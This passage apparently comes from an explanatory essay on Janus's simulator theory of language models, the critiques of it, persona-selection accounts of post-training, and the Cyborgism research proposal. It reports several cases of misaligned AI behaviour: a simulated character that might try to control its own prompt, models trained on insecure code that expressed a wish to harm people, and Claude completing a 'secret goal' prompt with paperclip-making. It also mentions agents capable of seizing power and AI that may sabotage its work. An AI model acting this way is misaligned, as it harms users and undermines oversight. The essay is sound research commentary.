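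The thesis assumes that training has produced a model that only predicts and has no other aim. Janus says so in a footnote and lists whether this holds as an open problem. Under the thesis, a simulated character could be a safety problem even if the model itself has no goals. Another footnote explains that training gives a base model no incentive to control its own prompt, but a character who realised that a language model was writing him might try to.

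### What came from the sessions

Janus credits the word "simulator" to "hours of GPT gameplay" and describes the listed reasons for choosing it as rationalisations. Janus mostly used GPT-3 for long simulations, some of them hundreds of pages, while researchers mostly tested it on short questions with one correct answer. Someone who had watched characters appear and disappear over such long texts was less likely to mistake a character for the model. Janus later wrote that most of the ideas had formed about two years before the essay, which puts them in the first months with GPT-3.

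The arguments about incentives came from the training procedure, not from reading generated stories. Pretraining never rewards a model for making its text easier to predict, and a reader who had never used a loom could work that out. The essay also drew on earlier ideas, quoting the philosopher David Chalmers, who compared GPT-3 to a chameleon soon after its release and suggested that it might be an engine that could drive many agents.

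The sessions helped people form hypotheses about language models but were a poor way to test them. An explorer who drops every branch in which a simulated character becomes incoherent can easily overestimate how well the model keeps such characters coherent.

Janus also drafted parts of the essay with GPT-3, using an early outline as the prompt. The published version marks the generated passages and links to the prompt and to a measure of how heavily the output was curated. In one passage, GPT-3 describes itself as a simulator of many characters, but this is not evidence for the theory because the outline already contained it.

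### Is "simulator" more than a name?

A reviewer on LessWrong argues that the essay's core thesis is wrong. The reviewer defines a simulator as something that predicts a system's behaviour by working through its development step by step, and says much of what a language model does can't work that way. Suppose a document gives a hash (a scrambled code computed from a password) and then the password. The writer had the password first and computed the hash from it. A model that reads the hash first can't recover the password by acting out what the writer did, because the writer never had to work backwards.

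Defenders reply that the review attacks a claim the essay doesn't make. On their reading, the simulation is the growing text, and the model supplies the rule for each step. They treat how the model computes a single token as a separate question. They think a base model is more like DeepMind's GraphCast than like many other weather forecasting programs. Those programs divide the atmosphere into cells and calculate how each affects its neighbours, while GraphCast learned from past weather how the whole pattern tends to change, without modelling the physics in each cell.

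The reviewer then asked what the theory predicts on this weaker reading, since almost any system that works in steps would count as a simulator. One defender's rule of thumb was to work out what real process most likely produced the text so far and expect the model to write what that process would write next. The reviewer thought this only restated how the model was trained. Another defender had already conceded that the framing was no more accurate than thinking in terms of next-token prediction, but thought it had the advantage of compressing several ideas into one word, so people can think further with it.

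This seems about right for the weaker reading, and it is a real benefit. In a favourable review, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist wrote that the essay had seemed obvious at first, but that its value became clear later because one sentence could now replace a separate argument against each mistaken claim about GPT. Janus has since agreed that the essay mostly says obvious things, and thinks most people who find it controversial have misunderstood it.

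According to the critical review, readers who misunderstood the essay had used it to argue that base models have no situational awareness, that language models can't outperform humans, and that making them bigger carries no risk. None of these conclusions follows from the fact that a model predicts text. GPT-4-base also scored better than chance on some tests of situational awareness, which counts against the first.

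The name "multiverse generator" faces a similar objection, since it would also suit a chess engine. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that any program that scores its options can turn the scores into probabilities and draw a branching tree.

The chess comparison also helps show what "simulator" adds. A chess engine scores moves by how good they are, while a predictor's probabilities reflect how often people play them. Two equally good moves therefore get the same score from the engine, even if people almost always play one of them. As one defender of Janus noted, AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game-playing program, can't take the first 20 moves of a game by Magnus Carlsen and continue in his style. It learned to win, while a model trained on many players' games learned to predict each of them. Both programs involve branching, but only the predictor can imitate a different player when the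 prompt changes.

### Abilities that no character has

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of alignment research, objected in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting people can be harder than being a person. His example is a list that gives the product of two prime numbers and then the primes. The person writing the list can start from the primes, but to predict them, a model has to factor the product. He concludes that it would be surprising if GPT models thought like humans, since their task is different from being human and harder.

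Part of this agrees with Janus, who also wrote that a system able to predict everyone would be more formidable than anyone it predicts. But the word "simulator" can obscure this by encouraging people to imagine a model as a theatre in which only the characters think. The critical review compares the model to an actor whose audience sees only the character. The actor may research a historical period, notice that a scene will be difficult and solve a problem with knowledge the character doesn't have, before fitting the solution to the role.

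Truesight, the ability to identify an author from a passage of text, is a plausible example of an ability that a model has but a character it simulates may never show. The model needed it to predict bylines and styles, but few people who comment on a forum could identify each other from a paragraph as confidently as GPT-4-base identified Gwern.

People who replied to Yudkowsky mostly accepted his argument about difficulty but disputed his conclusion. One commenter pointed out that the title and last sentence deny that GPTs are simulators, while the argument shows only that they are trained to predict. A system trained to predict could still produce simulations. Another commenter, on the LessWrong copy of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, wrote that people use "GPT" for two things, one of which is rightly called a simulator. Janus's essay similarly distinguishes the trained network from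 the program that repeatedly calls it and adds its output to the text. If "simulator" applies only to that repeated process, Yudkowsky and Janus can both be right, and how the network predicts each token remains an open question.

### What reinforcement learning changes

Janus's argument about incentives depends on where the scored text comes from. Let y be a document or an answer, p the model's probabilities and r the reward. In their simplest forms, the two kinds of training are:

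| Training | Aim | Source of y |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Minimise the average of −ln p(y) | Documents the model didn't write |
| Reinforcement learning | Maximise the average of r(y) | The model's own output |

In reinforcement learning, an early token can raise the reward by making a later success more likely. The model's output also determines what it has to handle next, just as the anime generator's choice of pose determined whether a hand would be visible. So the reason for expecting a pretrained model not to steer its situation no longer applies. Janus acknowledged this difference in the essay but left open how reinforcement learning would change a simulator.

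In *Jan's Shortform*, a critic of nostalgebraist's later work who had often discussed the matter with Janus writes that simulator theory works well for base models but "really struggles" to describe post-training. The critic calls it tempting to assume that post-training only changes the odds of different characters, because the theory would then carry over almost unchanged. The earlier formula for RLHF, which multiplies the base model's probabilities by a factor, fits this assumption. But a large enough factor can make almost any answer dominant, and the formula doesn't describe what the network has learned to compute to produce that answer.

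*Preface to Simulacra and Simulators* says that RLHF "foiled" some of Janus's frameworks. Janus had to start again, and moved on to the personalities and welfare of chat models. The preface still describes the older work as useful, partly because assistants get most of their knowledge from pretraining.

### Who took up the idea

The clearest early case of influence is Scott Alexander's 2023 post on Astral Codex Ten, which names Janus's essay and explains it to a general audience. Alexander then applies the idea to ChatGPT, and credits nostalgebraist with suggesting that ChatGPT is a GPT model simulating a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. He had previously thought that post-training turned the simulator into something else, but now thought it made the model play one character all the time.

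ChatGPT will say that it is a machine-learning model if raters reward that answer, and it would claim to be Darth Vader if they rewarded that instead. Alexander argues that the true statement shows no more self-knowledge than the false one, since training would produce both in the same way. This is a good reason to distrust an assistant's account of itself, but it doesn't rule out that a model also has some accurate information about what it is. Alexander wasn't sure that the theory helped with alignment beyond what people already knew from thinking about agents.

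Academic papers also took up Janus's vocabulary. *Role play with large language models*, which Murray Shanahan published in *Nature* in 2023 with McDonell and Reynolds, describes a chatbot as playing a part. Janus says the paper restates the ideas of *Simulators*. The connection is well documented, but the *Nature* paper isn't independent support for the explorers' ideas, because Reynolds and McDonell also wrote the paper on Loom.

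*Taming Simulators* (Bereska and Gavves, 2023) cites Janus's essay and restates the prediction orthogonality thesis. It illustrates the thesis with a story in which the model creates enemies for the hero, making the story more predictable and the hero's life worse. The paper also proposes a "simulator hypothesis", that a text predictor will simulate the causal processes behind the text if training optimises it strongly enough. This is close to the strong reading that Janus's defenders reject. The paper offers no experiment to support the hypothesis, so it is better evidence of how the idea spread and became a stronger claim than of whether it is true.

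The influence on work about conditioning is harder to trace, because ideas went both ways. Conditioning means controlling a predictive model by choosing what text it has to continue. Janus's essay *Simulators* lists several earlier posts on conditioning, including ones by Adam Jermyn, Johannes Treutlein, and James Lucassen with Evan Hubinger. Treutlein and Hubinger also commented on drafts of the essay. Hubinger and colleagues continued the discussion in 2023 with a long study of conditioning predictive models.

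*the void* (nostalgebraist, 2025) is a widely read essay about the assistant character. nostalgebraist had criticised narrow tests of GPT-3 before *Simulators* came out, and Janus quotes one of those criticisms. According to one reader's summary, the essay's core insight is that developers built the assistant from a very underspecified starting point, and models filled in part of the rest from what people say about language models. This takes the theory in *Simulators* in a new direction. A base model can infer a lighthouse keeper's character from thousands of older stories, but when developers first asked one to play an AI assistant, it had almost no earlier examples to draw on.

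In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic give the fullest statement of the idea from an AI company. In their account, a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They claim no originality and cite Janus, nostalgebraist, Shanahan, Hubinger and others, though citing them together doesn't show which idea came from whom. For the part about modelling characters' beliefs and goals, they cite both Janus and Jacob Andreas, who also wrote about it in 2022.

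Their version makes predictions about training. If a developer trains a model to give answer y to prompt x, they ask what sort of character would give that answer, and expect the Assistant to become more like that character. An idealised form of this is Bayes' rule:

P(character | x, y) ∝ P(character) · P(y | x, character)

Suppose the model starts with the odds in the first column, and the developer trains it on code with a security hole that the user didn't ask for. (All the numbers are invented.)

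| Character | Before | Chance of writing such code | After one example | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent helper | 98% | 1% | 62% | 4% |
| Careless helper | 1.5% | 20% | 19% | 24% |
| Malicious helper | 0.5% | 60% | 19% | 72% |

A malicious character would also behave badly outside programming, which would explain why models that researchers trained to write insecure code then expressed a wish to harm people. If the user asks for insecure code, all three characters are about equally likely to supply it, so training on that code barely changes the odds of each character. Researchers did find that changing the prompts to ask for insecure code prevented the bad behavior outside programming. Real training doesn't apply Bayes' rule exactly, but next-token prediction alone wouldn't have suggested that rewriting the request would help.

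In an experiment closer to the loom sessions, Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a sentence about not revealing its secret goal. The model continued by writing that the goal was to make paperclips, a standard example in writing about dangerous AI. They think it extremely implausible that post-training had given Claude this goal. The experimenters had already supplied the idea of a secret goal and the model filled in the most familiar one, much as the prompts for Trurl and Klapaucius had already supplied the idea that they were simulated.

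Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant accounts for all of a model's goal-directed behaviour. The underlying model might have aims of its own and play the Assistant to serve them, or it might only run the character, as an operating system runs a program. Janus had argued against assuming a player behind the roles, but that argument was about models trained only to predict. The title of an April 2026 post by nostalgebraist, "llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent", suggests a further difficulty for accounts built around one stable character, though nostalgebraist describes the observations as subjective in the subtitle.

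Some readers in Janus's circle thought the paper came late. One called it a nice summary of cyborgist views from about two years earlier and thought it didn't fit models with specially trained characters very well. Another said it was more than two years behind, while a third pointed to its new experimental results. When asked what to read to catch up, someone said that people mostly followed these ideas by talking in person. Outsiders can read what Janus published in 2022, but they have little way to check how far ahead the private discussion was.

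## Did steering base models help alignment research?

The explorers hoped base models would also help them do alignment research. In *Cyborgism*, published in February 2023, Nicholas Kees and Janus proposed that researchers steer base models by hand as an extension of their own thinking. Nobody seems to have measured whether this made anyone more productive, and Janus's account mostly describes indirect benefits.

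### Why not leave the work to agents?

OpenAI had recently published a plan in which language models would take over more and more alignment work while people supervised them. Kees and Janus thought base models were badly suited to this. A base model doesn't pursue a goal, loses track of long documents, and produces very different output from one run to the next. It also has little information about its present circumstances, and can't reliably give the date unless the prompt includes it. A company that wants an automated researcher has to fix all of these problems, but the same improvements would help turn the model into an agent capable of taking power from people.

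They also expected agents to be useful only briefly. Until a company has made these improvements, its models are poor substitutes for human researchers, and by the time the models are good enough to transform research, they may be close to dangerous. Kees and Janus therefore wanted to get as much useful thinking as possible out of models before that point, without bringing it closer.

They applied the same argument to more limited designs. A system that only carries out commands needs most of an agent's skills and differs mainly in waiting for the next command. A system that only answers questions still has to break a hard question into parts and keep track of them.

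The companies had commercial reasons to build agents, so a few alignment researchers could hardly slow them down by refusing to build any. The proposal therefore also depended on base models being useful enough to make up for what researchers gave up by not using agents.

### Goals from the person, variety from the model

In the proposal, the person decides where the work is going and the model supplies possibilities. Kees and Janus argue that each of the four weaknesses is also a strength if someone is steering the model.

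| Weakness in an automated researcher | Use to someone steering the model |
|---|---|
| Has no goal of its own | Will follow any line of thought, and a small change to the text can redirect it |
| Loses the long-term thread | Can start on a problem afresh, without the habits that keep a person stuck |
| Isn't tied to its real circumstances | Can take on any role and reason from an impossible premise |
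| Varies widely | Sometimes produces something far better than its average |

A base model is trained on text about far more subjects than any one researcher has studied, so it may connect a problem to a similar one in another field. It might also help two people from different fields work together by restating a formal argument in intuitive terms.

*Cyborgism* called for better tools, modelled on Loom, and for training people to use them. Later tools might show how early in the model's computation its prediction of the next token had settled, as a hint of how easy the prediction was, or whether the prediction depended on distant text or just the last few words. Researchers would practise with these tools until they could roughly predict where a text was heading. Kees and Janus also imagined models tuned to individual researchers, and recordings of brain activity as an addition to written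 prompts, though they warned that these ideas were extremely speculative.

### Three ways to fail

Kees and Janus listed three ways the plan could go wrong. The first was that it might simply not help much, and they admitted that most of their evidence was anecdotal. A commenter on the essay suggested estimating the possible gain with Amdahl's law, which engineers use for computers that share out part of a job. If a model takes over a fraction p of the work and does it instantly, the overall speed-up is at most

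S = 1 / (1 − p)

Handing half the work to a model makes a researcher at most twice as fast, and handing over 90% makes them at most ten times as fast. But a loom user still does nearly all of the reading and judging. In the earlier example of a 50-step session, the user has about 15,000 words to read, which takes an hour at 250 words a minute, however fast the model is.

Another commenter also cited Amdahl's law and doubted that the method would speed up research by even 50%, which would mean saving a third of the researcher's time. But Kees and Janus mainly hoped the method would make new kinds of thinking possible, and Amdahl's law can't rule that out because it only covers time saved on work that people already do.

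The second risk was that the project would end up building agents after all. Their example is a missile whose designer can improve its shape and aim but can't predict the wind perfectly. Adding a computer that corrects the course in flight makes the missile much more accurate, but it also makes the missile steer itself.

Loom creates a similar temptation. Each time a user picks one of four continuations, the saved tree gains three pairs, each with a preferred text and a rejected one, so a 50-step session yields 150 pairs. Companies use such data to train assistants, for example with DPO. Kees and Janus warned that people would always be tempted to automate the human's steering. Yet their own plans included training models on records of their use by people, and they proposed little protection against the risk beyond constant vigilance.

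They worried most about the third risk, that the tools would help capabilities researchers, who make AI systems more powerful, as much as alignment researchers. A writing tool might help alignment research more because it was wordier and more philosophical, but they expected most tools to help both. They considered avoiding public demonstrations and not making the tools too easy to use. But the better the tools worked, the less these measures would limit their spread, so they were prepared to keep tools private or shut the project down.

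The trick of having a model work in steps illustrates the problem, since it helps anyone who uses it.

### Is the human the only one steering?

Kees and Janus wrote that in a true cyborg the human is "the only one steering" and the most powerful part of the system. They argue that a base model never makes a prediction less accurate to bring about some outcome, so it adds no preferences of its own. They compare prompting it to rolling a ball over uneven ground, where the ball's path is hard to predict even though the ball has no goal.

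The AI safety researcher David Krueger objected that nobody knows how to tell whether a person still controls the cyborg they have become part of. Another commenter said the claim was important but true only under certain conditions, because the model's passages also give the text a direction. For example, the model can write a character who pursues their own goal.

The ball comparison supports this objection too. A slope has no preferences, but it still affects where the ball ends up. Similarly, GPT-4-base's poetic passages drew Janus's first long session with it away from the plan. Janus chose all of those passages, so the claim holds in the sense that nothing else was choosing branches. But the model's earlier text had partly shaped what Janus wanted by the end.

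The claim matters more for research on a particular question than for a story, where a better idea can replace the original plan. One could test it by asking ten people to write down different aims and then each start a loom session from the same prompt. Judges would try to match the finished texts to the aims. Guessing would give one correct match on average. If the judges matched most of the texts correctly, the users' aims had shaped them, but if the texts had all drifted to the same few themes, the model had supplied much of the direction.

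Long sessions can also make it hard for people to tell their own ideas from the model's, and so to judge how much they are steering it. One commenter who had used a similar method wrote that the barrier between their thoughts and the generated text disappeared, much as a player stops noticing the controller in a video game. They warned about lost sleep and about being hurt by what characters say. Janus had also felt the barrier disappear, and had deliberately designed interfaces to encourage this. Seeing several continuations at once helped Janus keep some distance, because it showed how arbitrary each one was.

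### What Janus gained

In the essay's appendix, Janus wrote that GPT-3 had "not been massively directly helpful" for alignment research, because the model was too weak and the research was hard. Janus had used it to draft forum posts from outlines, argue with simulated alignment researchers, and generate comment sections for draft posts. The model was also good at describing elaborate schemes for training AI systems with feedback.

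When a collaborator suggested an idea, Janus would often reply that GPT had already generated it days or months earlier. This was a running joke between them, but Janus says it was basically true. It is weaker evidence that GPT helped than it sounds, because trees thousands of pages long contain many ideas, and a good one is easy to recognise after a colleague has pointed it out. GPT could have saved the collaborator work only if Janus had picked out the idea first.

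Janus claimed larger indirect gains, saying that long sessions had led to the simulator theory and to an early understanding of why working in steps helps a model. Janus also reported noticing odd behaviour during these sessions, including mode collapse and characters who seemed to discover what they were. Mode collapse held up in later tests, which supports the claim that explorers notice things worth studying. Nobody has compared these findings with what researchers would have found by spending the same hours on ordinary experiments.

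The last gain was Janus's prediction that the next models would be much more directly useful and that the skill of steering GPT-3 would carry over to them. This was only partly true of GPT-4-base, which was easier to work with but sometimes harder to steer.

### From AI Safety Camp to Pantheon

In 2023, researchers worked on cyborgism at AI Safety Camp and in the MATS training programme. The camp team wanted to give the explorers' hunches a firmer basis by documenting sessions and building tools. It also hoped to produce a library of prompts for fields such as philosophy and alignment. Its members described the method in *The Compleat Cybornaut* that May, and two posts titled *Philosophical Cyborg* followed in June.

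The guide says that some kinds of writing can absorb surprises better than others. If a lighthouse story takes a strange turn, the model can continue as though the author meant it. In a scientific paper, one false claim is likely to lead to more. Technical alignment research, the guide says, is probably more like the scientific paper. Models of the time could help summarise the literature and write up results, in its view, but could not help produce sound new theories or experiments. So three months after the proposal, people trying it out already thought base models were a poor fit for the technical part of the work.

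In July 2024, Kees and Sofia Vanhanen released a different kind of tool, described in *Pantheon Interface*. The user types thoughts one at a time, and AI characters called daemons read them and reply with questions or comments. Kees and Vanhanen hoped the replies would prompt users to think of things they wouldn't have thought of alone. At worst, they wrote, the program would be a "rubber duck", something to explain a problem to.

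Each of Pantheon's default daemons first generates a long list of possible replies, and further prompts narrow the list to one. The program thus does most of the selecting that a Loom user does by hand, and leaves the writing to the person. One early user found many of the discarded replies better than the ones the daemons sent. One of Pantheon's makers had noticed the same thing, and explained that they favoured surprising replies because the daemons otherwise kept giving the same stock responses, a symptom of mode collapse.

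Kees and Vanhanen's project began with an objection to post-trained models, and they had meant to rely on base models much more. They spent a lot of time writing prompts for characters with interesting personalities, but these collapsed into "chaotic nonsense" as soon as they were given a user's text, which looked nothing like the prompt. A chat model coped better with an ordinary person's notes, so the daemons ran on one, GPT-4o by default, and the base model only suggested what the user might write next.

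### After Pantheon

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, a survey of active research programmes, gave cyborgism its own entry. It named Janus and Kees as the people involved, listed Pantheon as the year's only output, and put question marks for staff and funding. It estimated that 10 to 50 full-time staff worked on automated alignment research at OpenAI, the approach that cyborgism opposed. The reviewers spent only about an hour on each entry.

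The 2025 edition, by Arb Research, appears to have no separate entry for cyborgism among the programmes with new results. It mainly covers papers and blog posts and leaves out Discord, where much of the explorers' discussion took place, and its compilers warn that a project's omission is weak evidence about its relevance. The review's large "model psychology" section includes work on odd behaviour in language models. Janus thought explorers were good at finding similar behaviour, but the review doesn't attribute the work to them.

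Kees and Vanhanen expected to move on to other projects after Pantheon. Vanhanen co-founded Mosaic Labs and is now its chief technology officer, working on new interfaces for language models and on using AI to help people reflect on their thinking. Janus had turned to chat models. LessWrong's topic page for *Cyborgism* is still a stub.

None of these projects published a measure of research output. *Pantheon Interface* mentions uses such as journaling, planning projects and overcoming a blank page, but doesn't compare the results with work done without the program. Researchers could have written half of their proposals with a loom and half without, and asked colleagues to judge them blind. But such a small group might have struggled to write enough proposals to detect a modest difference.

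By 2026, research assistance had mostly developed in the direction Kees and Janus opposed. AI companies were building agents that write code and run experiments under human supervision, and many alignment researchers were working on how to use them safely. Arb Research lists 22 outputs from 2025 on getting useful work from AI systems that may be trying to sabotage it, and 17 on monitoring models' written reasoning. This counts against the expectation that steering base models would be the better way to get useful work from AI, but it doesn't settle whether building agents was safe. In some kinds of research, people also kept more of the control without steering a base model. Arb Research had language models sort more than 3,000 links for its review, giving them one simple task at a time and checking the results. When it asked a model to reorganise the field's categories, the results weren't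 very good, and its staff went through the links by hand.
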